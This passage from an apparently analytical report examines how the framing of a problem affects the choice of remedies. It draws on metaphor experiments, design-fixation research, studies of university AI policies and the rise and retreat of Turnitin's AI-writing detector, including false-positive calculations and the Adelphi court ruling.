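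In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) attributed the missing effect to the scoring. Both teams had counted one of the five remedies, developing neighbourhood watch programmes and doing more community outreach, as enforcement. In an earlier survey, 35 people had given it an average of 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but in 2014, 242 people gave it an average of 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted it as reform, and combined 350 people from the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues with a new sample of 526. The effect reappeared, at about five points in each sample.

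Under the old scoring, the same pooled data had shown the opposite result: the "virus" readers leaned more towards enforcement. The new survey is a good reason to change the scoring, but the result is fragile because it reverses when one of the five remedies changes category.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a cleaner test without the disputed remedy, asking 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better schooling. Of those who had read "beast", 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent of those who had read "virus". The researchers reported a significant result because 54.4 per cent of all choices matched the metaphor, more than the 50 per cent they expected by chance. Comparing the two groups directly is less convincing, because the gap of 7.6 points has a margin of error of about 8.5 points. The true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points. When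 the researchers pooled this sample with the other two, for a total of 1,123 people, the frame did predict the choice.

| Experiment | People | Task | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, several metaphors | 485 | Propose a remedy | 74% | 56% |
| Same paper, one word | 253 | Propose a remedy | 71% | 54% |
| Same paper, one word at the start | 178 | Choose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
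| Same paper, one word at the end | 172 | Choose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues 2014, largest experiment | 697 | Rank five remedies | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2015, pooled and rescored | 876 | Rank five remedies | 34% | 30% |
| Same paper, new test | 521 | Choose between two remedies | 61% | 53% |

The effect was much smaller in the later, larger samples. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky stressed that the metaphor made a bigger difference than party politics, with gaps of 18 to 22 points between the metaphors and 8 or 9 between political groups. In the 2015 test, Republicans and Democrats were 22 points apart, almost three times the gap between the metaphors. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016) supports a version of the original claim. The remedies people chose depended on the content of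 the frame, but not on whether the text put it as a metaphor or a simile.

A single word probably shifts the choice of remedy by a few points. But "beast" and "virus" are weak framings because the text around them stays the same. A university that describes AI use as misconduct also says who is at fault and which office should act. That could have a larger effect, though the Addison experiments can't be used to estimate how much larger.

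### Engineers who copy a flaw

People often encounter a remedy before they have thought about the problem. Many universities, for example, received an AI detector inside software they already used. Research on design fixation covers this situation. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) defines design fixation as a restricted search for solutions caused by an unconscious bias from earlier experience, knowledge or assumptions.

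Jansson and Smith ran the first experiments in 1991. They asked student designers to sketch ideas for a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Half the students also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate faults, some of which broke the instructions. Crilly and Cardoso report that these students tended to repeat the main features of the picture, including its faults, even when instructed to avoid particular ones. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* adds that Jansson and Smith found the same in four design problems and among experienced designers.

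The groups were small. *Design fixation* (2023), an anonymous outline of the 1991 paper posted on a Chinese mind-mapping site, reports that one experiment had 15 students who saw no example and 16 who saw one, and that the professionals were 13 volunteers from one company in Texas. But many researchers have since repeated the basic design. In *Fixation or inspiration* (2015), Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan combined 43 studies and found that people who saw examples produced more ideas resembling them and fewer kinds of ideas. Their ideas were also more novel, so a narrower search is not always worse.

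Expertise gives little protection against fixating on an example. *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception* (Linsey, Tseng and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment at a workshop of about 50 people who taught or studied engineering design. Participants had to invent a device for shelling peanuts without electricity. One group received only the task, another also saw a poor example, and a third saw the example along with analogies and other prompts. The example narrowed the experts' ideas, though the prompts reduced this effect, and the experts only partly noticed the example's influence.

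Telling people to ignore an example did not work for Jansson and Smith, but Linsey and colleagues cite a later experiment by Chrysikou and Weisberg in which instructions describing an example's faults cancelled its effect. Linsey and colleagues also cite Purcell and Gero, who suggested that designers are more likely to fixate on an example that uses principles from their own field. If that holds outside engineering, a conduct officer would be more likely than a lecturer to treat a detector as the natural starting point.

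Removing the example may not keep people from fixating on one idea either. Researchers at Michigan, Limerick and Iowa State watched new engineers design without an example, and the engineers tended to stick to their own first idea, according to the University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas* (2020).

These studies show how a first solution limits later ones, which is slightly different from a first description limiting them. Crilly and Cardoso note that designers can also fixate on one interpretation of a problem, but most of the research covers only the early stage of generating ideas for physical products.

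### Experiments on AI risk

The AI experiments use larger samples and more realistic settings, but they mostly don't measure which safeguard people choose. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and it presented AI mainly as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. They recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for and attended a webinar. In their 2024 article for the London School of Economics, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, they report that stories engaged legislators as well as expert information did.

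This experiment is unusual because it reached real lawmakers at work. But a click shows only that an office was interested, and the same office might later support a licensing law, a research subsidy or nothing. The results are about getting AI onto a legislator's agenda, which happens before anyone chooses a remedy.

Another dispute is whether warnings that AI could wipe out humanity draw attention away from harms it already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on this question, with 10,800 people in all in the United States and Britain. Those who read dramatic warnings remained worried about present problems. "The public discourse shouldn't be 'either-or'", Gilardi said in a University of Zurich statement. Hoes had dismissed the extinction scenario as "sci-fi doom" when announcing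 the paper. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, objects to that phrase but accepts the finding, because any bias Hoes had would have pushed toward the opposite result.

So a new framing doesn't necessarily displace an old one in people's minds, though it may still do so in a budget. A person can worry about extinction and job losses at once, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them.

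Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They say that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and they tested messages on 1,063 people to support the argument. Their organisations want messages that move people to act, but such messages may not lead people to the right safeguard.

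Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, came closer to studying support for rules. They presented AI's environmental effects as good or bad to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans and measured their beliefs, policy preferences and intended behaviour. Both versions describe an environmental issue, so the design is better suited to testing whether people want more regulation than whether they want a different kind. A direct test of the second question would describe the same AI incident as a privacy breach to some people and as a dangerous capability to others, then ask both groups to divide the same budget among the same safeguards.

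### When the first message wins

In the Addison report, a metaphor influenced which remedy readers chose when it appeared in the first sentence but not when it appeared in the last. Those readers saw no competing description. Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, studied what happens when people receive competing messages in different orders. Messages that arrive together tend to cancel each other out. When they arrive days or weeks apart, most people give more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one has faded.

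The exceptions are people who think carefully about a message when they receive it. They form an opinion then and tend to keep it, so for them the earlier message has the advantage. *Counter-Framing Effects* (2011), a follow-up by Chong and Druckman, found that people motivated to form strong opinions from the first frame tended to defend them against later ones.

This weakens any simple claim that the first framing of an AI risk determines what follows. A description that nobody repeats should stop influencing the general public within weeks. Its influence could last longer among specialists, who have reason to form firm views early and who often write the rules. It could also last if an institution keeps using the description in its forms and statistics, even after people have forgotten the original announcement.

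### Organisations, money and years

Thibodeau and Boroditsky paid their online participants $1.60 for five or six minutes. Each person answered alone, and nobody had to pay for the remedy or work with it afterwards. A university committee differs in all these respects. Its members may arrive with several framings, which could weaken one another as Chong and Druckman's simultaneous messages did. Or the chair may set the agenda, so that everyone hears one description first. Experiments on individuals cannot show which is more common.

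Price could matter more than any framing effect measured so far. Participants in the Addison experiments could choose extra patrols or better schools without paying for either. San Francisco State gave up its AI detector because of a fee, and a shift of five or eight points in people's preferences would have done little to prevent that.

The experiments also covered short periods. Chong and Druckman's covered weeks, while Berkeley's contract with Turnitin runs for ten years. Neither Thibodeau and Boroditsky nor Steen and colleagues later told their participants that the description had been wrong and asked them to choose again, which is the situation that matters most for lock-in.

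A longer experiment could include all three. Groups would receive a budget and one of two descriptions of the same risk, then buy safeguards over several rounds. Halfway through, the researchers would tell every group that its description was mistaken and give them all the same better one. Some groups could then exchange their safeguards for free, and the others would have to pay. If groups with different first descriptions ended up with similar safeguards when switching was free but different ones when it cost money, the first framing would have lasted because of what people had already bought. If the difference remained even when switching was free, the cause would be how people think about the problem.

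## Studies of policy texts: which framings appear with which safeguards

Unlike the people in the framing experiments, real institutions have budgets, staff and existing rules to consider. They also put many of their decisions in writing. A university's AI policy usually describes the problem and sets out remedies, so researchers can compare the two across dozens of universities, or across governments.

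### How researchers code a policy

A researcher collects the policies of a defined group of institutions, usually by searching their websites, and keeps those that mention AI. Coders then label the passages. One label might mark passages that treat AI use as misconduct, another rules about personal data, and another offers of training. The researcher can count how often a given description and a given remedy appear in the same policy.

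Few studies count how often each framing appears with each safeguard. Many use Bacchi's method, in which researchers infer a text's framing of the problem from the remedy it proposes, so these studies cannot test whether framings and remedies are associated.

### Counting words in 96 UK policies

The closest study is Illingworth's *What UK university AI policies actually do*, which the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, published in May 2026. Illingworth started with the 163 UK institutions that can award degrees and, on a single day in February 2026, collected all 96 AI policies that the public could find without logging in.

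Illingworth read 15 of the policies and drew up two lists, one of 34 detection terms, such as "plagiarism", "penalty" and "Turnitin", and one of 43 education terms, such as "critical thinking" and "assessment design". A policy's framing ratio is the number of times detection terms appear in it divided by the number of times terms from either list appear. The ratio runs from 0, when only education terms appear, to 1, when only detection terms do.

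The 96 policies had an average score of 0.215. By this measure, 83 of them (86 per cent) were education-led, nine were balanced and four were detection-led. Averages were similar across most types of university, from 0.179 for older universities outside the Russell Group of research universities to 0.223 for those founded since 1992. Specialist institutions averaged 0.312, but there were only six of them and their scores ranged from 0.022 to 0.791.

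The ratio is probably biased towards education, because universities use the most common education words, "learning", "guidance" and "support", in almost anything they write for students, including pages about penalties. The most common detection word, "misconduct", has few other uses.

### Reading 19 of the policies closely

Illingworth therefore chose 19 policies with high, low and middling scores, from all four types of institution, and coded them paragraph by paragraph with 31 labels. Five were genuinely educational, two were balanced, four presented compliance rules in the language of education, and eight were detection-led. Illingworth concluded that the word count had been misleading for 12 of the 19. It had put all eight detection-led policies in the education-led group.

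Loughborough University's policy has a good deal of language about honesty and scholarship, and its score of 0.364 counts as education-led. But it tells students to save the AI's output, write an acknowledgement, describe how they used the tool and reference it. Illingworth regards these four steps as a way of keeping evidence for a possible misconduct case. The University of Southampton scored only 0.081. Its policy opens with the hope that graduates will be critical users of digital tools, then warns of disciplinary action and lists acceptable and unacceptable uses. At the University of Liverpool, staff may treat a student's refusal to declare how they used AI as a sign that the work is not their own.

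Another reader might have made some of these judgements differently. For example, they might have called Loughborough's four steps educational, because saving a source and citing it is also ordinary scholarly practice. Illingworth coded all 19 policies alone and has co-written a book arguing that universities should trust students, and trust is one of the principles behind the coding scheme. The scheme and the full text of the policies are public, so anyone can repeat the coding.

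### Misconduct rules as a home for AI guidance

Seven of the 19 policies were part of a university's academic misconduct rules. Illingworth judged six of those seven to be detection-led, compared with two of the other 12.

| Where the AI policy sits | Detection-led | Other |
|---|---|---|
| In the misconduct rules | 6 | 1 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | 10 |

Where a policy sat was therefore a much better guide than a count of its words. If location and framing were unrelated, a split this lopsided would come up about once in 160 tries. That figure is rough, because Illingworth picked the 19 for variety rather than at random.

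Durham University's policy was the exception among the seven. It is more than 9,000 words long and separates misconduct from use that is merely unwise or unethical, which it keeps out of the disciplinary process. It applies only to courses that Durham runs with the Church of England and theological colleges. The university's other AI guidance is internal.

This result is partly circular. Illingworth's scheme includes a category for institutional structure, and the study counts placing AI guidance inside misconduct rules as one way a policy can work as a compliance document. A coder who knows that a policy comes from the misconduct rules may also be more likely to call it detection-led. A second coder could remove much of this doubt by reading the same texts without their headings and web addresses.

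Cause and effect could also run the other way, with universities first choosing a punitive approach to AI and then finding a place for it. Illingworth considered this and found that the misconduct rules were older than the AI guidance in every case examined. Staff had added AI to rules that already assumed students might be cheating, and the new guidance kept that assumption.

UK universities, including those that put their AI guidance elsewhere, had misconduct procedures before chatbots arrived. The University of Stirling and Canterbury Christ Church University placed their guidance with teaching or study skills, and Illingworth rates both among the best. Already having misconduct rules therefore cannot explain why some universities chose to use them for AI and others did not. A registrar who already thought of chatbots as a way to cheat would naturally have turned to those rules, in which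 case the framing came first. Or the people in charge of the rules may have been the first to act. The published policies are consistent with both explanations, and only minutes or emails from early 2023 could show which is right.

The study also leaves out 67 institutions. Illingworth could find no public policy for 28 of them, and for the other 39 the web address no longer led to one. Only 18 per cent of specialist institutions had a publicly readable policy, compared with 75 per cent of the Russell Group. Policies behind a login might be harsher or gentler than the public ones, and Illingworth does not claim to know which. The figure of eight in 19 is also not an estimate of how many British universities have detection-led policies.

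### Other offices and other safeguards

In the United States, AI guidance more often comes from the IT department. LaFrance (2026), in *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, studied about 400 web pages and documents from 2025, covering the leading public university in each of the 50 states. At 42 of the universities, the IT department or a similar unit had published AI guidance, while only 17 mentioned AI in their academic integrity code. Forty-six had rules about data or which tools people could use, the kind of safeguard an IT department would choose, and 49 required or recommended that students disclose AI use. All 50 let instructors decide whether students could use AI in a course.

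This looks like the British result with a different office in charge, but the totals are also consistent with a weaker link between the office and the rules. If 46 universities had data and tool rules and only 42 had guidance from IT, at least four of the eight without IT guidance still had the rules. Federal law on student records applies to all 50 and could have led to data rules whichever office wrote the guidance. LaFrance attributes the pattern to an older division of authority, in which academics decide about teaching and administrators about legal compliance.

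LaFrance also rated the tone of each university's rules and found only eight of them restrictive. The rating relied heavily on phrases such as "unauthorized use" or "responsible use", so it may have the same weakness as Illingworth's word count and understate how many universities are mainly policing students.

The framing researchers find can also depend on which documents they search. In *Policy analysis of higher education institutes in Ontario, Canada*, Miron and Facciolo studied how policies describe student misconduct involving AI. Between January and May 2025, they searched the websites of 49 public universities and colleges for academic integrity policies and separate AI policies. Nineteen of the integrity policies mentioned AI, mostly as a kind of misconduct or as "unauthorized use". An integrity policy will nearly always describe AI as an integrity problem, whatever the institution's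 privacy officers think. The study doesn't show how many of the 49 institutions had addressed AI in their privacy or computing rules.

The only separate AI policy that qualified as a real policy in the study came from Seneca College, and it had a different framing and different safeguards. It focuses mainly on privacy and security. Staff and students may use tools that the IT or teaching departments have helped to assess, but may not log in to public AI services with their Seneca accounts. This is a single case, but it fits the British and American pattern.

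None of the 19 Ontario integrity policies explains how staff would establish that a student had used AI. So the misconduct framing often appears in policy texts without detection, the safeguard people most associate with it. Some of these institutions may still use detectors, since universities usually record software purchases in budgets and contracts rather than in integrity policies.

### One remedy under several framings

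In early November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, Luo searched the websites of the top 20 universities in the QS world rankings for public rules on AI in assessment. Nineteen had them. *A critical review of GenAI policies in higher education assessment* (Luo, 2024) reports that these rules mentioned data safety, fairness and the need to redesign assessment, but mostly framed AI as a misconduct risk, with students handing in work that was not their own.

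Universities had little national guidance. Luo cites Schiff's 2022 review of 24 national AI strategies, which found that they largely ignored the use of AI in education. Universities instead extended their existing rules about getting help from other people to cover chatbots. One told students that consulting an AI counted as getting help from another person unless the instructor had said otherwise. Another acknowledged that human writers, like AI, draw on associations they have picked up elsewhere, but still compared handing in AI text to using a ghostwriter.

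Some of these universities recommended redesigning assessments, as do people who think the essay has failed as a measurement. But one of them did so for a different stated reason, that better-designed assignments make students less likely to cheat. Sorting universities by their remedies would have put this one in the wrong group.

This example also counts against the idea that a cheating framing stops people from thinking of other remedies, since staff who were worried about cheating did think of changing the task. The framing may still affect the kind of task they choose. One university advised its teachers to set work that AI could not yet do well. Such work does not necessarily test what the course is meant to teach, and it may need replacing whenever AI improves.

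Luo looked only at prominent universities, reasoning that others copy them. Luo did not study what happened to students, but suggests that those who use AI legitimately may feel stigmatised.

Two studies of the AI policies that Australian universities wrote under pressure from their regulator, TEQSA, seem to disagree. *Institutional alignment with TEQSA's generative AI principles in Australian universities* (Atif, Jha and colleagues, 2026) scores 39 universities against two principles from a 2023 TEQSA paper, using 537 documents from April and May 2025. The principles are that universities should prepare students to use AI ethically and that assessment should give trustworthy evidence of what students can do. Thirty-four universities scored high on both. *Guardrails or Handbrakes*, a James Cook University project led by Grace Jefferson that covers all Australian universities, reports that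 policies most often treat AI as a matter of misconduct and pay little attention to its use in learning. Its findings are preliminary and come without counts.

Both could be right. Atif and colleagues gave credit for a theme that appeared anywhere in a university's documents, while Jefferson was interested in which framing dominates. A university could also score highly on the ethics principle just by mentioning responsible AI use in general terms, without any plan for teaching or assessment. Atif and colleagues warn that the scores may reflect a show of compliance with the regulator.

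Atif and colleagues' figures on individual safeguards are more informative. Thirty-eight of the 39 universities ask students to acknowledge AI use, so that rule cannot help distinguish one framing from another. Detection tools appear in the documents of 21 universities, and authentic or secure assessment appears in the documents of 21. Atif and colleagues don't report how many universities have both, but the number must be between three and 21. A small overlap would mean that Australian universities have split into two camps, much as the framing theory predicts, while a large one would mean that most have mixed the two approaches and the theory explains little.

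### How governments describe the problem

In *Governing AI Decision-Making*, Mark and Morison (2025) use Bacchi's method to examine how the United States, the European Union and China describe algorithms that make or inform public decisions. Their sources are policy papers, proposals and official statements from 2020 to early 2025. They identify the American framing of the problem as an "innovation gap", the European as a "trust deficit" and the Chinese as a "stability risk", and argue that each framing led to a different kind of regulation.

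The argument is plausible, but the design makes it hard to test. Mark and Morison chose documents partly because they had been important in shaping regulation. A government's description of the problem was unlikely to enter the sample if it had not influenced regulation, so descriptions and rules were likely to match. They also trace the three framings to older political commitments to market freedom in the United States, the protection of rights in the EU and state control in China. Those commitments could have produced both the framing and the regulation, without the framing shaping the regulation.

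Giving each government a single label also hides some variety. For example, the European Commission wrote in its 2020 white paper, one of the documents that led to the EU's AI Act, that AI "brings both opportunities and risks".

The three governments began with different descriptions of the problem, but their approaches have been converging. According to Mark and Morison, all three have softened their approach since 2024 and put innovation ahead of precaution. Money may explain much of this. Corporate investment in AI, including mergers and acquisitions, passed $252 billion worldwide in 2024, and in early 2025 the United States announced a $500 billion infrastructure project and the EU a plan to raise €200 billion. If the first framing had fixed the course of regulation, a shared economic change should not have moved all three governments in the same direction so soon.

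### Danish universities that started differently

A policy records the remedy people chose, but not the one they would have chosen if they had described the problem differently. The nearest substitute is to compare similar institutions that started from different positions. *Danish university policies on generative AI* (Driessens and Pischetola, 2024) describes a small example. Denmark's eight public universities are free to set their own rules on AI in exams. In January and February 2023, seven announced some kind of ban. The IT University did not, and let the people running each course decide.

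Most of the seven stricter universities had dropped or loosened their bans by early 2024 and moved towards the IT University's position, so their first response had not settled the matter. Aarhus University relaxed its rules after the winter exams of 2023, saying it had to keep up with changes in society. Driessens and Pischetola mention talks between the universities, an expert group that a minister set up in June 2023, and pressure from students, employers and politicians. They had to piece together much of this history from newspaper articles, because the universities had replaced their early guidelines online. Studies that collect policies on a single date, as Illingworth's did, cannot show such changes.

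The comparison has two weaknesses. The IT University specialises in technology, so it may have been more relaxed about AI for reasons unrelated to how it first described the problem. The University of Copenhagen's ban covered only exams in which students could not use aids anyway, and left the rest to individual teachers, so the seven universities did not all start with the same rules.

By early 2024 the Danish policies dealt with three problems, each with its own remedies. To protect exams, universities had rules on when students could use AI and how they should acknowledge it. Because chatbots make things up, universities advised people to check the output and left much of the responsibility to them. Concern about personal data narrowed the choice of safeguards, but universities still arrived at two different solutions. The University of Copenhagen had no data agreement with OpenAI, so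 its teachers could not require students to use ChatGPT. The Technical University of Denmark and Copenhagen Business School discouraged ChatGPT and bought licences for Microsoft's Copilot, under terms that keep Microsoft from using the data to develop its chatbot.

The policies also left out some remedies. Driessens and Pischetola found almost nothing about the energy that AI uses or the people who label its training data. Universities already consider sustainability in their travel rules and could have done the same for chatbots. Perhaps nobody thought of it, or a committee discussed it and decided it belonged in another policy.

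A ban on AI in exams is also about the easiest safeguard to drop, since doing so takes little more than a new paragraph on a website. If safeguards last because they are hard to replace, bans should be among the first to go, while the Copilot licences should last longer because they come with contracts and staff and students will get used to the software. Those safeguards were still new in early 2024, when Driessens and Pischetola finished collecting their material.

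## Case history: universities and the cheating framing

Many universities acquired AI detectors in 2023, and a growing number dropped them in 2025 and 2026. Their reasons help show whether they changed their minds about the problem or only about the detectors.

### A second score in the plagiarism checker

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, Turnitin added an AI score to the plagiarism checker that many universities already used. A staff notice at San Francisco State dated this to February 2023, whereas Raets's notice from the University of South Australia, *Turnitin AI Writing Detection report disabled*, dates it to April. Lecturers saw the score next to the familiar similarity report in Feedback Studio, the part of Turnitin where they mark essays.

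The similarity report points to a source, but the AI score rests only on cues in the writing. Steptoe's *AI And Plagiarism In Higher Education* (2026), a law firm's guide for universities, lists uniform sentence structure among the cues. Johan Steyn, a South African consultant interviewed in Mashabane's *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026), says detectors measure perplexity, roughly how hard a text is to predict. Machine text tends to be predictable, but so does a student's plain writing, especially in a second language.

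The score can also change with the software. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that a draft and a final version might score differently because Turnitin had updated its detector between the two.

### Washington State University's figures

Before Washington State University dropped its AI detector, an undated page of its guidance, *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI*, warned instructors about false positives and possible bias against non-native writers of English. But the detector was built into Canvas, the university's online course system, and the guidance left each instructor to decide how much weight to give its results. An instructor who suspected a student had to try to meet with them, decide whether a violation was more likely than not, and report it. The student could then appeal to a hearing board.

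On 11 February 2026, vice provost Bill Davis told instructors that the university had cancelled Turnitin's AI detector. Davis (2026) gave three reasons in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*. First, Turnitin put its false positive rate at 1 to 2 per cent, so even at 1 per cent, "almost 1,485" of the 148,547 assessments on which the university used Turnitin in autumn 2024 had probably been falsely flagged. Second, students were distressed and angry about false accusations, and a third of the hearing board's AI cases between 2023 and 2025 had ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's output was the only evidence. Third, students could not see their own score, so they could not raise a problem before the instructor did.

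The first figure is too high. Only a human-written paper can be a false positive, so a 1 per cent rate gives 1,485 false flags only if nobody used AI on any of the 148,547 papers. Suppose that a share *p* of the papers is AI-written, that the detector flags a share *f* of human-written papers by mistake, and that it catches a share *s* of the AI-written ones. Then:

- false flags = *f* × (1 − *p*) × 148,547
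- correct flags = *s* × *p* × 148,547
- share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]

The table assumes that the detector catches 80 per cent of AI-written papers. The shares of AI-written papers are also assumptions, because nobody knows the true share at Washington State. The first three columns of results use a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and the last uses 2 per cent.

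| Assumed share of AI-written papers | Human-written papers flagged | AI-written papers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Same share at a 2% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,485 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1,471 | 1,188 | 55% | 71% |
| 5% | 1,411 | 5,942 | 19% | 32% |
| 10% | 1,337 | 11,884 | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 743 | 59,419 | 1% | 2% |

As AI use rises from nothing to a tenth of papers, the number of wrongly flagged papers falls by only 10 per cent, but the share of flags that are wrong falls from all of them to one in ten. The share matters to an instructor judging a flagged essay, and the number matters to a university estimating how many honest students might be accused. Both depend on the false positive rate, and Davis noted that some studies put it higher than Turnitin does.

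Surveys do not show which row is closest to the truth. HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) found that 94 per cent of UK undergraduates use generative AI for assessed work, but some of them may only use it to check their grammar. Turnitin's data are more useful because they estimate how much of a submission is AI-written. According to *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026), the company reported that 53.6 per cent of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 contained some AI writing and that 10 per cent were more than 80 per cent AI-written.

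These figures include the detector's mistakes. If it flags 10 per cent of papers and has the error rates assumed above, the true share of AI-written papers is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 11 per cent, and about 9 per cent of the flags are wrong. Washington State's papers are from a year earlier and another country, so its share may have been different.

The averages also hide differences between students. Goldbach, whose company sells software that records how a student writes, cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. If a detector performed that badly at a university where a tenth of these students' papers were AI-written, 87 per cent of its flags on their papers would be wrong. In *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, the University of Melbourne reasonably objects that critics often cite poor free tools and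 not Turnitin's, but this does not establish how well Turnitin's detector does with the same students.

### What a third of hearings can show

The hearing figure is not an error rate either, because it leaves out students who accepted a charge, rightly or wrongly, and did not appeal. University rules already barred instructors from relying on a detector alone, and the board could clear a student for that reason without deciding whether the student had used AI. Davis did not give the number of cases, and a third of 12 cases would be much weaker evidence than a third of 600.

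The figure does show that a rule about using the score had failed in many contested cases. The university had told instructors that a score was not enough, but some submitted nothing else.

Some faculty members drew a different conclusion from the same facts. A forum post in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* complained that the university had cancelled the tool mid-semester without notice or consultation. The main objection to the tool concerned a misuse that was already banned, and some instructors used the score only as a prompt to compare an essay with the student's earlier work. The post also asked how the university had measured students' distress and what would replace the detector in online and writing-heavy courses, which cannot easily move to supervised work. Meanwhile, the university was buying more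 AI products and encouraging people to use them.

The university could have dealt with the banned misuse by having the Center for Community Standards, which receives the reports, return any that contained only a score. That would have protected students from the weakest cases and let careful instructors keep using the tool. It would not have helped students who falsely confessed because a score frightened them.

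The Senate replied that the subscription was up for renewal and the university could drop the AI detector then. This fits the prediction that changes cluster at renewal dates, but the renewal date explains only when Washington State acted. Davis's reasons were about errors and fairness, and the university kept paying for the plagiarism checker.

### The Adelphi ruling

Two weeks before Davis's memo, a court in New York had overturned a case that began with a detector. The ruling is Supreme Court, Nassau County's *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026). (In New York the Supreme Court is a trial court.)

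In November 2024 a first-year student at Adelphi University handed in a history essay. The student belonged to a support programme for autistic students and had worked on the essay with one of its tutors. The professor ran the essay through Turnitin, which gave an AI score of 100 per cent, and reported the student. The student denied using AI and sent in results from two other detectors, both of which put the chance of AI writing at zero. Adelphi's academic integrity officer recorded a violation and ordered the student to attend a plagiarism workshop.

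The professor then wrote to the student in some surprise, having expected the integrity office to look at the evidence and reach its own decision. Instead, the system seemed to treat a student as responsible unless the student objected again. The student appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear the student's record. The professor's email had undermined the charge. Adelphi had not let the student bring an adviser, although its own code promised one, and the officer had ignored the results from the other detectors. The same person made the decision and heard the appeal, which made the appeal meaningless. Marber did not rule on whether detectors work. According to Newsday, Adelphi had told the court that Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and that the professor had also relied on the essay's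 content and ten years of experience.

The professor left the decision to the integrity office, and the office accepted the professor's report, so it is unclear whether anyone evaluated the score. This kind of procedure does less damage in a plagiarism case, where anyone can check the matching source in the file.

Steptoe contrasts the ruling with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which a federal court sided with the University of Minnesota in October 2025. The university had expelled a doctoral student over an exam, and nobody had used a detector. The professor thought the answers did not match the student's earlier writing and included ideas the course had not covered. The penalty was far heavier than in the other case, but the university won, largely because it followed a fair procedure, with detailed notice of the charge, an advocate, a hearing and an appeal. Two cases cannot establish a pattern,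 but they suggest that the risk of a wrong accusation remains without a detector.

### Switching off the AI score

Several universities in other countries have made the same choice as Washington State, and the table lists the reasons each gave. The sources include the University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), Collier-Reed's letter to the University of Cape Town, *Introducing UCT’s AI in Education Framework*, and Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025). Mashabane covers Stellenbosch and Free State, and the University of New England (UNE) in Australia published its own notice.

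| University | AI detector off from | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco State, US | June 2024 | New charge for the tool |
| Waterloo, Canada | September 2025 | Unreliable, and biased against second-language writers |
| Cape Town, South Africa | October 2025 | Unreliable, and a risk to trust and fairness |
| Stellenbosch, South Africa | End of 2025 | Unreliable |
| Curtin, Australia | January 2026 | Trust, clarity and better assessment |
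| Washington State, US | February 2026 | False positives and students' distress |
| New England, Australia | February 2026 | New assessment design made it unnecessary |
| Free State, South Africa | July 2026 | Inaccurate, and a risk to people's rights |

Curtin, Washington State, New England and Free State all said they would keep Turnitin's text matching. They removed only the newest part of the misconduct system, which was also the easiest to remove. One would expect this if investment protects a safeguard, but text matching still catches copying, so keeping it is not in itself evidence of lock-in.

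New England is the only university in the table that dropped the tool because it had changed how it understood the problem. Most of the others cited concerns about the tool's accuracy. Under New England's new scheme, students may use AI freely in learning tasks and do assurance tasks in controlled settings, where staff can spot misuse without the AI score.

The tool may also influence the framing. Sukaina Walji, who directs Cape Town's centre for teaching innovation, told Mashabane that removing the detector had let staff and students "move past the adversarial framing of detection". Walji was defending the university's decision and offered no data, but the account is plausible, since seeing the detector's percentage next to every essay regularly reminds people of cheating.

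The list leaves out universities that made no announcement. The University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg never used detectors, because it knew from the start that they made mistakes. North-West University, also in South Africa, still uses one as a first indicator, citing accuracy above 98 per cent and a false positive rate below 1 per cent. Bristol and Melbourne have also kept theirs, with warnings about how to read the results.

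### The dispute over students' essays

In Britain, the strongest recent pressure on Turnitin came from a dispute over data. A change to its user agreement planned for 14 July 2026 would have allowed the company to use students' work to improve or develop AI tools, according to *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* (Carrillo, 2026). Carrillo also cites an estimate that 98 per cent of UK universities use the software.

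University bodies intervened the day before Turnitin was due to change its terms. Turnitin paused the change, then confirmed that its terms would stay the same for the 2026/27 academic year, as Piatt (2026) told staff at Sussex in *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes*. The company has denied the accusations about its use of students' work, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026).

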